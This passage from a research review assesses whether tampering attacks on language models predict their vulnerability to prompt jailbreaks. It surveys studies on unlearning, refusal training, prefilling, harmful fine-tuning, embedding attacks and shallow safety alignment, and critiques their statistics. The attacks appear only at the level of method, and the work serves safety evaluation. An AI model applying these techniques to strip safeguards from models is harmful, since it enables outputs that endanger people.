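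TAR was the only method that withstood the attacks. According to the paper's text, one of the nine fine-tuning attacks raised the accuracy of TAR models by more than ten points, but the largest rise in the table is eight. Che and colleagues don't treat TAR's resistance as a success because the models had lost most of their general ability.

### Correlation with the best prompt attack

To test whether tampering could predict vulnerability to prompts, Che and colleagues compared the rise in accuracy from each tampering attack with the rise from the most effective of the five prompt attacks on the same model. Results from embedding attacks, latent attacks, pruning and benign fine-tuning all tended to correlate positively with those from the prompt attacks, with p values near zero.

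A p value is the probability that a correlation at least this strong would appear by chance if none existed. It is a poor guide to how strong the correlation is. With 65 independent models, a correlation of 0.4 would give a p value of about 0.001, even though one measure would account for only 16% of the variation in the other. The models are also not independent, as Che and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. They use the p values only as a guide to the shape of the data, not for formal tests.

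Che and colleagues are also unclear about which attacks correlate. Their text lists the four above but then refers to them as three. The caption to the main plots lists fine-tuning, embedding and latent attacks, without specifying the kind of fine-tuning. It most likely means benign fine-tuning, because the caption for a later test describes benign fine-tuning as *continuing* to correlate. On this reading, they don't claim a correlation for adversarial fine-tuning, the attack that recovered the most knowledge.

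The results for the best checkpoints suggest why. Prompts recovered eight points from RMU and only two from RR, but the strongest tampering attack recovered 31 points from RMU and 40 from RR. A developer choosing between them would pick RR based on the prompt results and RMU based on the tampering results. Across the eight unlearned models in the table, the points recovered by prompts and by the strongest tampering attack correlate at about 0.4. The correlation is positive only because of ELM, which was the most vulnerable to both kinds of attack, and TAR, which resisted both. It is negative among the other six models. Eight pairs of rounded figures are too few to be conclusive, but they give no reason to rank models by how much the strongest tampering attack recovers.

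### Adversarial fine-tuning as a conservative estimate

Adversarial fine-tuning gave a better upper bound on the success of prompt attacks. For each model, Che and colleagues took the better result from two fine-tuning attacks, one training a LoRA adapter and the other training all the weights. That result matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. Neither fine-tuning attack was consistently stronger, so using only one would probably have produced more exceptions.

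This is an observed bound, and parts of the design made it more likely to hold. The prompts were universal, whereas a real attacker can tailor a prompt to each request, so the 64 successes were against a weakened form of prompt attack. The paper also reports the mean result of each gradient-guided prompt attack, unless stated otherwise, but the better of two fine-tuning attacks. A comparison of worst cases would use the best run of both kinds of attack.

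On every unlearned model in the table except TAR, the best tampering attack exceeded the best prompt attack by 23 to 40 points. Tampering may overestimate how badly prompts can compromise these models, or the prompt attacks tested may have missed stronger prompts. The data can't distinguish these explanations because nobody knows the worst prompt for any of the models.

### The hidden attack

Researchers who know which prompt attacks they are comparing against may unintentionally choose tampering attacks that outperform them. To guard against this, Che and colleagues included a proprietary prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Only the co-authors affiliated with the institute knew how it worked. They ran it on the same data and in the same way as the other prompt attacks.

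The success of pruning and benign fine-tuning still correlated with the success of the hidden attack, with p values near zero, but the correlations were generally lower than before. Adversarial fine-tuning did at least as well as the hidden attack on 60 of the 65 models, down from 64.

On at least four of the five exceptions, fine-tuning had matched or beaten all five public prompt attacks, so the hidden attack must have been stronger than any of them on those models. This one unfamiliar attack raised the number of models on which the estimate was too low from one to five. Like the public attacks, it was universal and used a single message. A tailored or multi-round attack might have produced more exceptions.

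This is still the study's best evidence that the estimate extends to new attacks, because most of the team could not have adapted their methods to it. On 92% of the models, the new attack did no better than fine-tuning.

### Whether tampering adds information

A developer will have run prompt attacks anyway, so tampering is worth doing only if it improves on what those attacks reveal. Che and colleagues tested this with linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of other numbers. They tried to predict the highest success of any prompt attack on a model, this time including the hidden one, from the results of only a few attacks.

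They fitted the weights on models from all but one unlearning method and then predicted the results for the method left out, repeating this for each method in turn. This resembles the situation of an evaluator who receives a model trained in an unfamiliar way. To measure the fit, they used a modified form of R², the usual measure of explained variation:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\text{mean squared error on the left-out models}}{\text{mean squared distance of their scores from the training average}}$$

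An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the regression did no better than guessing the average of the models it was fitted on. The standard formula instead uses the average of the left-out models, which an evaluator wouldn't know in advance.

With four attacks as inputs, adding tampering raised the fit from 0.77 to 0.83. Che and colleagues call these values r, the correlation coefficient, in the text, but the caption for the same analysis gives a gain in R² of 0.05 to 0.1. If the values are r, the share of variation explained rose from 59% to 69%, and if they are R², it rose from 77% to 83%. Both gains fall within the caption's range, so the range is consistent with either label.

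Che and colleagues also tried every set of three attacks and listed the five with the smallest errors:

| Attacks in the set | Typical error | R² |
|---|---|---|
| BEAST, PAIR, embedding | 4.5 points | 0.59 |
| Human prompt, AutoPrompt, LoRA fine-tuning | 4.6 points | 0.76 |
| BEAST, AutoPrompt, LoRA fine-tuning | 4.6 points | 0.76 |
| GCG, PAIR, benign fine-tuning | 4.7 points | 0.82 |
| Human prompt, embedding, LoRA fine-tuning | 4.7 points | 0.69 |

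The paper prints the errors as 0.0453% and so on, but they must be fractions of 1, like the accuracies. An error of 0.0453% would mean that the models' worst-case scores were almost identical, but the prompt results above differ by many points.

All five sets contain at least one tampering attack. Three contain adversarial LoRA fine-tuning, though Che and colleagues do not single it out as correlating with prompts. Like attack A in the example with five invented models, it may help by correcting errors from the other inputs. The regression's errors are still large for practical purposes. On the eight checkpoints in the earlier table, the best public prompt attack raised accuracy by 4.5 points on average, which is about the size of the typical error. The regression could therefore flag a model with unusually high risk but could not reliably separate RR from RMU.

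The gain from adding tampering also depends on how Che and colleagues selected the inputs. They compared the best R² from any set made up only of prompt attacks with the best from any set at all. The second value can never be lower, because the prompt-only sets are among the candidates. Their procedure left out one of the six prompt attacks, and the remaining five form only five sets of four. Adding six tampering attacks raises the number of sets to 330, and the best of 330 will tend to look better than the best of five even if the tampering attacks add no predictive value.

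A second analysis is somewhat reassuring. They predicted the success of every prompt attack and averaged the results, instead of predicting only the worst one, and tampering brought no consistent improvement. If the larger pool had produced the whole gain in the first analysis, it should have produced one here too, assuming they selected the sets in the same way. They explain the difference by saying that prompt attacks resemble one another and so predict one another well on average, whereas tampering works through different mechanisms and helps more with the extremes.

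### How unforeseen the attacks were

Both the 64-model result and the regressions rely on prompt attacks that Che and colleagues call held-out because no defence in the study had trained against them. But four of the five public attacks are well-known methods, and some are closely related. GCG and AutoPrompt, the two most effective, correlate at 0.88 across the models. When the procedure leaves out GCG, AutoPrompt can remain among the inputs and provide most of the same information.

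Che and colleagues reply that this makes their result conservative. The prompt attacks in this experiment are so alike that they predict one another unusually well, which leaves little for tampering to add. A new kind of attack might have much less in common with the existing ones. Prompt tests would then predict it less well, and tampering would add more than the regressions suggest.

The first half of this argument is convincing, but the second half assumes that tampering still helps predict a new attack when other prompts no longer do. The hidden attack is the only one that most of the team didn't know, and tampering correlated less strongly with it. To settle the matter, one would need to know whether the public prompt attacks lost more of their predictive power than tampering did. One could test this by leaving the hidden attack out of the inputs, predicting only that attack, and checking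 how much tampering improves the prediction.

### A second biology test

WMDP-Bio is a stand-in for whether a model can help someone cause harm, which is what developers care about. Che and colleagues therefore also used a separate benchmark of dual-use biology (knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses) from the UK AI Security Institute. The models' scores on the two tests correlated at 0.64, so about 41% of the variation in one goes with variation in the other.

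Because of this overlap, the success of a tampering attack on WMDP-Bio could appear to predict scores on the institute's test merely by reflecting how well a model does on WMDP-Bio. To remove that effect, the researchers predicted each model's score on the institute's test from its WMDP-Bio score and kept only the residual, which is the actual score minus the predicted one. If a model's predicted score is 50% and its actual score is 58%, the residual is eight percentage points. They then checked whether the success of tampering on WMDP-Bio correlated with these residuals.

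Most of the correlations were weak, with pruning and benign fine-tuning again the exceptions. Che and colleagues conclude that tampering can be informative about new attacks on the same task but not necessarily about a new task. An evaluator worried about several kinds of harm would therefore need to tamper with the model and measure the result separately for each. The residual test is demanding because it excludes everything the two benchmarks have in common, and tampering could still be linked to the second test through that shared part.

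### How many independent cases there were

The 65 models are not fully independent data points. Neighbouring checkpoints from the same training run share most of their training, so if fine-tuning outperforms the prompts on one, it will probably do so on the other.

If the 65 models were independent, 64 successes would rule out a true success rate below about 93% at the usual 95% confidence level. If all checkpoints of a method behaved alike, there would be only eight independent cases, and even eight successes would be compatible with a true rate as low as 69%. The strength of the evidence is somewhere between the two. The same applies to the correlations. A correlation of 0.4 would be very unlikely to arise by chance among 65 independent models, but would do so about one time in three among eight. The regressions test generalisation the right way, by leaving out a whole method at a time,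 but they still rest on eight methods.

Using several checkpoints from each training run may also have produced some of the correlation. Attack success is the rise in accuracy, and a model can regain only what it has lost. Early in training, a model still scores close to 70%, so neither kind of attack can add much, while later both can add more. Two attacks could therefore appear to agree across the checkpoints of one run simply because the success of both depends on how much knowledge was suppressed. Weighting by unlearning score reduces this effect, because early checkpoints then count for little, but doesn't remove it. The amount suppressed isn't the only influence, though, since prompts recovered almost nothing from the best RR checkpoint, which had lost 44 points. The published checkpoints make it possible to compute the correlation among models that had lost similar amounts, which would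 show whether the attacks also agree for other reasons.

All 65 models also descend from one model with eight billion parameters, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Che and colleagues list this as a limitation. Using one base model let them vary the unlearning while holding everything else fixed, but the results could reflect how that model stores and loses biology knowledge. Larger models, or models from other developers, might respond differently. The study's jailbreak tests can't show whether they do, because the nine models tested are also versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

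## Tests on models trained to refuse harmful requests

All 65 models had undergone unlearning. Refusal training suppresses compliance rather than knowledge, so a few steps of fine-tuning could work well against one safeguard and badly against the other. Two 2025 studies compared tampering attacks and prompt attacks on models trained to refuse harmful requests.

### Nine versions of one model

Che and colleagues used nine existing models in their second experiment. One was the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and seven were versions that other developers had trained further to refuse more reliably. Three of these seven had ordinary refusal training, and a fourth had learned to refuse even when someone had already written the opening of a harmful reply for it. The other three were trained with techniques from the unlearning experiment: representation rerouting, latent adversarial training and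 TAR. The ninth model had been trained to comply with any request.

Che and colleagues ran the same eleven attacks, this time scoring the responses with the StrongREJECT grader. They measured attack success as the increase in harmful compliance over plain requests. The fine-tuning attacks used 2 to 16 steps. As before, they compared the better of LoRA and full fine-tuning with the best of the five prompt attacks.

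Fine-tuning did better on eight of the nine models, all except the one built to comply. If a model already answers 90% of harmful requests, no attack can raise that rate by more than ten percentage points, so which attack adds more is largely chance. Testers also don't need tampering to learn that such a model is unsafe, because they can see it answer plain harmful requests. The exception therefore does little to weaken the claim.

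The eight successes support it only weakly, though. Like the eight unlearning methods, they are too few to rule out a much lower true success rate, and all eight models descend from the same model.

Tampering showed no clear correlation with the public prompt attacks. Che and colleagues attribute this to the small sample, and they may be right. With nine models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to be significant at p < 0.05. If the true correlation were 0.4, a sample of nine would reach significance only about one time in six. But the result would look the same if there were no correlation, so this comparison doesn't show whether tampering can rank models trained to refuse by their vulnerability to prompts.

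### Cascade

Che and colleagues also tested the nine models with a second private attack, Cascade. It comes from Haize Labs, a company that looks for weaknesses in AI models, and uses a conversation of several messages, whereas the tampering attacks used single messages.

Cascade and fine-tuning were the most effective attacks in the experiment. The success of tampering attacks correlated well with Cascade's but did not tend to exceed it. Che and colleagues attribute this to Cascade's strength and its use of several turns, which give an attacker opportunities that a single message does not.

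Adversarial fine-tuning rarely did worse than prompt attacks on the unlearned models, but on the models trained to refuse harmful requests it did not generally outperform Cascade, an existing prompt attack. A developer who treated the fine-tuning score as an upper limit on what prompts could do would have underestimated Cascade.

The correlation with Cascade is also calculated from nine models, one of which was built to comply. No attack can produce a large rise on that model, so it probably lies in the bottom corner of the plot, where a single point can strongly affect the correlation. Suppose that the rises on the other eight models were spread evenly between 40 and 80 points for both attacks, with no relation between the two, and that the rise on the ninth was five points for each attack. The correlation across all nine would be about 0.66. Recalculating the reported correlation without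 the ninth model would show how much it depends on that model.

### 727 attempts per request

The second study, *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2025), covers many more models. Strong prompt attacks take so much computation that most research groups can't run them on many models, so the team looked for a test that would predict the results of those attacks with much less computation.

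For the compute-intensive test, the researchers combined six attacks into what they call a synthetic red-teamer, which tried 727 prompts per request. GCG supplied 250 of these, and AmpleGCG, a language model trained to write similar strings of tokens, supplied 200. Another 112 came from jailbreak templates written by people, 100 from AutoDAN, an evolutionary search that starts from such templates, 40 from BEAST and 25 from PAIR. The researchers counted a request as broken if any prompt worked. They tested 33 open models on 300 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard collection, making more than seven million attempts in total.

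This set of attacks was stronger than the five public prompt attacks that Che and colleagues ran, which had to use the same added text for every question. Several attacks in this set could adapt to each request and try many times.

The models came from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma, Phi and Qwen families. Some had defences such as Circuit Breakers or adversarial training, while others had been trained further only for usefulness. The paper's text gives a total of 33 models, but its appendix lists 36, made up of 24 published models and 12 checkpoints that the team trained from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Three of the published models are also among the nine that Che and colleagues tested.

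Beyer and colleagues tried three proxies, tests that take little compute, on the same requests. The simplest sends the request unchanged and checks the model's answer. The second, prefilling, also leaves the request unchanged but writes the first words of the answer, such as a phrase that agrees to help, and the model continues from there. Prefilling changes only text, but it is text that a chatbot's users normally can't edit. People who run a model on their own computers can always prefill, and when the paper appeared, some companies also allowed it for models on their servers. The third proxy, an embedding attack, is the only one that tampers with the model.

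The researchers measured the cost per request on an Nvidia H100, a processor widely used for AI. Multiplying by 300 gives the cost of testing one model:

| Test | Seconds per request | Time for 300 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Six prompt attacks | 1,731 | 144 hours |
| Embedding attack | about 5 | 25 minutes |
| Prefilling | about 1 | 5 minutes |
| Plain requests | about 1 | 5 minutes |

### Straight lines and rankings

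Beyer and colleagues judged each proxy by how well its success rates correlated with those of the six attacks. They used two main kinds of correlation, and the proxies ranked differently on each.

Pearson correlation, used in the earlier example with five invented models, reaches 1 only when the points lie on a rising straight line. When it is high, one can estimate the second score from the first with a simple formula.

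Spearman correlation applies the same calculation to ranks. One orders the models by each score, gives each model its position in both orders, and correlates the positions. If no two models tie, this simplifies to

$$r_s=1-\frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where n is the number of models and $d_i$ is the difference between model i's two positions. Spearman correlation is 1 whenever the two scores put the models in the same order, however uneven the gaps between them.

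Suppose plain requests succeed on five models 0, 1, 2, 5 and 60% of the time, and strong prompt attacks succeed on the same models 20, 60, 90, 97 and 100% of the time. Both scores rank the models identically, so every rank difference d is zero and the Spearman correlation is 1. The Pearson correlation is only 0.49 because no straight line fits the scores well. Four of the models are at 5% or less on plain requests but range from 20 to 97% on strong attacks.

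### How well each proxy did

The real data had much the same shape. Plain requests generally succeeded less than 5% of the time, except on models that the six attacks broke almost completely. Across model families, plain requests therefore had a low Pearson correlation with the attacks. But they had the highest rank correlations, including on Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that two scores put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders:

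| Proxy, across families | Spearman | Kendall | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 0.94 | 0.83 | roughly 92% |
| Embedding attack | 0.90 | 0.73 | roughly 87% |
| Prefilling | 0.79 | 0.61 | roughly 81% |

The last column can be calculated from Kendall's τ if there are no ties. Beyer and colleagues don't say which proxy each of the last two rows of coefficients belongs to. The assignment shown here is inferred from their conclusion that prefilling is generally the weakest proxy.

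Beyer and colleagues report a best Pearson correlation of 0.87 for plain requests and embedding attacks together. This figure almost certainly belongs to the embedding attack, since plain requests fitted a straight line badly. In their 2025 workshop version, the best Pearson correlation is 0.86 and the best Spearman correlation is 0.97 instead of 0.94, so small differences between these coefficients don't mean much.

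The pattern was the same within a single model family, Llama 3. Plain requests had a Pearson correlation of 0.62 with the six attacks, lower than either of the other proxies, because several models almost never complied with a plain request. Both rank correlations for plain requests were at least as high as those for the other two proxies.

In the third comparison, Beyer and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the Circuit Breakers method for between one and 300 steps and tested whether the proxies could identify the most robust checkpoint. All three proxies were roughly linearly related to attack success. The researchers write in the text that plain requests again had significantly higher rank correlations, but in the caption to the same results they describe all three proxies as having similar coefficients. They also tried continuous adversarial training, which uses embedding attacks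 as training examples, but compared only four checkpoints, which a random ranking would put in the right order one time in 24.

Correlations across training steps are also easier to obtain than correlations between unrelated models. If a model steadily becomes more robust with training, any measure of robustness will correlate with the attack results, and so will the number of training steps. A proxy is useful to a developer here only if it can detect when further training stops improving robustness.

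### Whether ranking models requires tampering

A developer who only wants to know which of several models is most vulnerable to prompts can send each a few hundred harmful requests and count how many it answers. This requires no access to the weights, and it ranked models slightly better than the embedding attack did, at about a fifth of the cost. Ranking refusal-trained models is therefore not a good reason to tamper with them.

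However, the embedding attack had higher rank correlations than plain requests when there were fewer than 50 prompts. Plain requests did better with 50 or more. If a model complies with 2% of plain requests, the chance of seeing no compliance is 67% with 20 requests, 36% with 50 and 0.2% with 300. With a small sample, many robust models therefore score exactly zero and can't be ranked against each other.

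As Beyer and colleagues expect, the same problem returns as models improve. If a model complies with one plain request in a thousand, 300 requests will produce a score of zero three times out of four. A tester would need about 3,000 to be 95% sure of seeing at least one failure. At a second each, these would take 50 minutes, far less time than the six attacks, but the tester would have to find 3,000 suitable requests.

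An evaluator could instead ask the same questions many times. Beyer and colleagues took one answer per request and always chose the model's most probable next token, so asking again would have produced the same answer. Chatbots usually choose tokens with some randomness. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) used such randomness when they sent 50 unchanged AdvBench requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat. With one answer per request, an automated judge following the StrongREJECT instructions found no successes. With 100, it found at least one success for 50% of the requests, although some of the answers were incoherent or off-topic. Repeated sampling can thus reveal differences that a single answer misses. The important question here, still untested, is whether it ranks many models in the same order as strong attacks do.

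The case for embedding attacks is stronger when a developer needs to know how vulnerable a model is, not just whether it is more vulnerable than another, as release decisions often require. At every number of prompts, the embedding attack had a higher Pearson correlation with the success rate of the resource-intensive attacks than plain requests did, so its score gives a better estimate of that rate.

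One could fit a curve to the plain-request scores instead of a line, but the curve would be very steep in the range where all but the weakest models fall. A small sampling error in a model's score would therefore cause a large error in the predicted success of the attacks. For example, a 3% success rate on 300 requests means nine successes, and the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 1 to 5%, which covers most of that range.

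These results don't show that the embedding attack gives a conservative estimate. Beyer and colleagues looked for a predictor, and they don't claim that embedding attacks succeed at least as often as the six prompt attacks. They also compared the proxies one at a time, so their results don't show how much an embedding attack improves the estimate once a developer has run plain requests. Developers will almost certainly run those, since they take only a few minutes. Che and colleagues used regressions to address the matching question for unlearning, and the data from the 33 models would allow the same analysis for refusal.

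### Models, judges and attackers

Beyer and colleagues describe their models as having fewer than ten billion parameters and recommend checking the results on models of other sizes and with other attacks. Two of the published models, Mistral Nemo and Phi-4, are slightly larger, but all 33 are far smaller than the leading commercial systems.

The collection also ranges from models with almost no safeguards to models with specialised defences, which makes ranking easier. Choosing between two late versions of the same product is harder for a developer. Even with 250 prompts per model, *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* found statistically significant differences in attack success between only 14 of 21 pairs of models, without correcting for the number of comparisons. Rankings within the other seven pairs might reflect only noise.

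Errors by the automated judges could inflate the correlations, because the same judges scored the proxies and the prompt attacks. If they tend to mistake one model's style of refusal for compliance, that model will look vulnerable on every test, and the correlation will rise for a reason unrelated to its safeguards. Judges do make such mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual checks on judges don't account for how differently models write or how much attacks distort their output. Three of the four researchers on the proxy study also worked on that paper. *Know Thy Judge*, a study of commonly used safety judges, found that small changes in the style of an answer could greatly change a judge's performance.

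These errors matter more when an attack makes many attempts. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless reply in a thousand, and its mistakes were independent, it would report at least one false success in 727 replies about 52% of the time. For a plain request, which gets one reply, the chance would be 0.1%. Beyer and colleagues reduced this risk by requiring two judges to agree, but both judges can make the same mistake. Different scoring methods can also give very different results. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into rarely used languages, and measured a success rate of 96.0% when they searched the replies for refusal phrases but 2.7% with the StrongREJECT-style judge. Many of the replies had only translated the request back into English.

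The 300 requests all come from AdvBench, though this may matter less than the choice of attacks. *Fair ASR* (2026) compares jailbreaks that use equal numbers of queries to the target model. Changing the dataset shifted the success rates of five of seven attacks driven by language models by at most 4.2 percentage points. Changing the language model that wrote the attacks shifted some averages by up to 10.8 points. This is relevant to PAIR because Beyer and colleagues used Vicuna-13B, an early open model, to write its attacks.

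The synthetic red-teamer also leaves out important kinds of attack. Its human-written templates are a fixed list, so no person studied a model's replies and changed tactics, as the human competitors could in the study by Nasr and colleagues. It has no multi-turn attacks, which were the ones that tampering did not outperform in the nine-model experiment.

A ranking based on one set of attacks may not hold for another. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) reports tests of 30 attacks on ten models under the same conditions. The weakest models were vulnerable to almost every attack. On GPT-3.5-Turbo, for example, every attack succeeded at least 50% of the time, and the average was 78.8%. On newer and stronger models, success rates varied extremely widely, and some models with low averages were still very vulnerable to particular attacks. A proxy that predicts average vulnerability could therefore identify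 the weakest models reliably but miss a serious vulnerability in one of the strongest, which a developer is more likely to release.

### Newer and larger models

Two larger studies from 2026 extend parts of this work, but neither repeats the comparison between tampering and prompt attacks.

*Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) tested prefilling on 50 recent open models of many sizes. With enough different openings to choose from, prefilling succeeded almost every time on nearly all of them. A test that nearly every model fails can't rank them, which fits prefilling's poor performance in the earlier study.

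In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran nine tampering attacks, including embedding attacks and several kinds of harmful fine-tuning, on 21 open models with up to eight billion parameters. Five of the models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with published defences, including Circuit Breakers, latent adversarial training and TAR. For each attack on each model, the researchers tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by no more than 10%.

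For every model, at least one attack raised the StrongREJECT score above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. Che and colleagues likewise found that fine-tuning could break every refusal-trained model they tried. But strong tampering may predict differences between models poorly, because worst-case scores that all lie between 0.74 and 1 can't differ much even if some models resist prompts far better than others, as with attack A in the earlier example. An evaluator who searches 40 settings per attack may therefore get a more cautious but less informative estimate than Che and colleagues got from a few short runs.

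The choice of harm measure also affected these scores. Across tampered models, the rise in StrongREJECT scores had a correlation of 0.71 with the rise on JailbreakBench, another collection of harmful requests, but only 0.54 with the rise on a third benchmark, PolicyEval. Both are below the 0.90 correlation that Beyer and colleagues found between embedding attacks and prompt attacks, using the same requests and judges for both. The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that tampering tests would correlate less well with prompt tests if the two used different harm measures.

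Hossain and colleagues released their code and also ran attacks on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters. Running a strong set of prompt attacks, including multi-turn ones, on the same models would show whether embedding attacks still predict how well prompts work at that size, and how often fine-tuning still outperforms prompts.

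## Why different attacks might succeed on the same models

The correlations in these studies are between attacks that researchers have already run. A developer can use them to predict vulnerability to prompt attacks that don't exist yet only if whatever makes a model vulnerable to today's attacks will also make it vulnerable to future ones. Without such a shared cause, a correlation found across 65 models might not hold for the next one.

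One possible explanation is that the attacks all defeat the same safeguard. Safety training may leave the harmful capability in place and put only a thin barrier in front of it. A jailbreak, an optimised vector and a few steps of fine-tuning would then all work by getting past that barrier, so a model with a weak one would be vulnerable to all of them, and probably to new attacks too. The explanation fails if the attacks work in unrelated ways, because a training method could then block one and leave the model vulnerable to the others.

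### A barrier a few words deep

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, looked for such a barrier in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-IT, small chat models from Meta and Google. The Llama model began its answers to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96% of the time. The team then tested the base versions of both models, which had no safety training. The Llama base model gave harmful answers 69% of the time, but only 2% of the time when its answers were forced to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma, the rate fell from 85% to 1%. Models learn in pre-training that text starting as a refusal usually continues as one, so safety training can make a model look safe by changing only its first few words.

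Safety training seems to mainly change a model's predictions for the first few tokens of an answer. Qi and colleagues compared the next-token probabilities of each base model and its safety-trained version at every position of a harmful answer. The two differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less afterwards. When the team supplied the opening of a harmful answer, the share of cases in which the safety-trained models went on to produce harmful content rose from almost none to over half as the opening got longer.

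The researchers attribute this to the training data. People who write example replies don't write ones that start to help and then refuse. Once a model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never begins a harmful reply on its own, so training that scores its replies has almost no harmful ones to penalise.

This would explain why different attacks work. GCG searches for a suffix that makes an agreeing opening likely, and the embedding attack that Schwinn and colleagues described has the same target. Randomly sampling many answers occasionally yields one that doesn't open with a refusal. Fine-tuning also fits this explanation, because training Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples changed the probabilities of the first few tokens most. Attack success rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

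The best evidence that the barrier is a common cause comes from experiments that change it. Qi and colleagues trained a model on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, which made it more robust to suffix attacks, supplied openings and repeated sampling. Defending against fine-tuning needed a different remedy, which limited how far further training could shift the probabilities of the first tokens. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that standard preference training was still shallow, while a staged version suppressed harmful text 2.7 times as strongly between tokens 20 and 100. The staged version also made models more robust to supplied openings.

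### Attacks that make harmful requests look harmless

The barrier may also depend on how a model represents the request. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) studied this in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, using small transformers trained on artificial data. Each input paired an operation with an object, much as a request might pair "design" with "cycle", which is harmless, or with "bomb", which is harmful. Safety training taught the models to give a single null output for harmful combinations.

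The team subtracted the weights before safety training, $W_0$, from those after it. The difference, ΔW, was small, but it strongly affected harmful inputs and had almost no effect on harmless ones. It pushed the activations of harmful inputs in directions that the original weights hardly used, so harmful and harmless inputs formed separate clusters. Llama-2 and Llama-3 models showed the same clustering.

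Jain and colleagues then attacked the artificial models with several kinds of jailbreak and with optimised embeddings. Successful attacks produced activations close to those of harmless inputs, so ΔW barely acted on them. This directly supports the shared-safeguard explanation, because a text attack and a tampering attack got past the same weight change in the same way. However, they analysed only attacks that succeeded, and the jailbreaks were artificial too.

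They also varied the strength of the safeguard by setting the weights to

$$W_\alpha=W_0+\alpha\,\Delta W$$

α scales a model's safety training, from none at 0 to the normal amount at 1. Raising this one number above 1 made the model with the weakest safety training substantially more robust to several jailbreak attacks, without harming its performance on harmless inputs.

A later test on a real model partly supports this. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) examined Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct after tampering that removes a direction associated with refusal from its activations. The tampered model refused every harmful request whose activations stayed distinct from those of harmless requests. It answered some of the requests whose activations had moved closer to the harmless ones but refused several others, so resembling a harmless request isn't enough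 on its own to get an answer.

All this work concerns refusal, whereas Che and colleagues found their clearest correlations in unlearned models. One of the three training methods in the artificial experiments is called unlearning, but it trains the model to refuse instead of giving a harmful reply. A model trained with RMU or RR to lose its biology knowledge answers multiple-choice questions wrongly instead of refusing them, and starting its reply with an agreeing phrase won't correct its answers. The main evidence that the knowledge in these models is weakly protected is how much of it a single step of fine-tuning recovered, but that doesn't show that prompts recover it in the same way.

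### What the principal components show

Che and colleagues used principal component analysis to look for a common cause. Their data form a table with a row for each of the 65 models and a column for each of the eleven attacks, so each model can be treated as a point in eleven-dimensional space. The analysis finds the direction in which the points are most spread out, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread, and so on. Each direction is a component, and its share of the total spread is the variation it explains.

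With two attacks whose results are equally spread and have a positive correlation of r, the first component explains

$$\frac{1+r}{2}$$

of the variation. If the attacks are unrelated, that is 50%. If they always rise and fall together, it is 100%, and a single number per model tells you both results.

Three components explained 89% of the variation across the 65 models and 96% across the nine models in the refusal experiment. Che and colleagues infer that different attacks "exploit models via related mechanisms". The eleven attacks aren't independent tests, but these figures are weaker evidence of one shared safeguard than they appear.

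A single safeguard would produce one dominant component, but the 89% figure is the variance explained by three components together. If the attacks fell into three groups, with perfect agreement within each group and none between groups, three components would explain all of the variance even though the models had three unrelated weaknesses.

The 89% figure also depends on how widely each attack's results vary. Che and colleagues describe centring the results but not rescaling them, so attacks that produce large, variable rises count for more. If the two kinds of adversarial fine-tuning had standard deviations of 15 points, the other nine attacks had 3, and no two attacks were related, the first three components would still explain 86% of the variance. The real spreads probably differ less. Among the eight best checkpoints, the standard deviation was about 11 points for the strongest tampering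 attack and 4 for the best prompt attack. A difference of this size inflates the figure but would not produce 89% if the attacks were unrelated.

Small samples further inflate the share of variation that three components explain. If eleven unrelated attacks had equally spread results, three components would typically explain about 40% of the variation across 65 independent models and about three-quarters across nine. The 96% for nine models is therefore less impressive than the 89% for 65. The 89% is also weaker evidence if checkpoints from the same training run behave alike, since with only eight independent cases the chance level would again be about three-quarters.

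The components give mixed evidence on whether some models are generally weaker than others. In the refusal experiment, every attack contributed to the first component with the same sign, as one would expect if they were. But the one model built to comply could have produced this pattern by itself, just as it could have inflated the correlation with Cascade. Across the 65 models, the first component mainly separated the two adversarial fine-tuning attacks from the rest.

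### Which attacks agree

Individual prompt attacks correlated with one another at 0.78 to 0.97 across the 65 models. The tampering attacks correlated less strongly and less consistently, both with prompt attacks and with one another. This fits the paper's view that tampering works through different mechanisms from prompts, but that view is hard to reconcile with its inference from the principal components that the attacks share mechanisms. Both can be true if the mechanisms overlap only in part.

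Hierarchical clustering, which starts with each attack on its own and repeatedly joins the most similar attacks or groups, mostly put attacks with similar algorithms together. But LoRA and full fine-tuning, despite training on the same kind of data, were less alike than prompt attacks and latent attacks were. Pruning and benign fine-tuning clustered with the prompt attacks that don't use gradients.

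That last grouping may arise because pruning and benign fine-tuning, though neither aims at harmful content, test how easily a small disturbance upsets the safeguard, and a prompt is also a small disturbance. Adversarial fine-tuning also trains the model towards the suppressed behaviour. This would explain why adversarial fine-tuning was the best upper bound on prompt attacks but not the best predictor of which models they would break, and why pruning and benign fine-tuning still correlated with the hidden attack.

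### Equal harm through different damage

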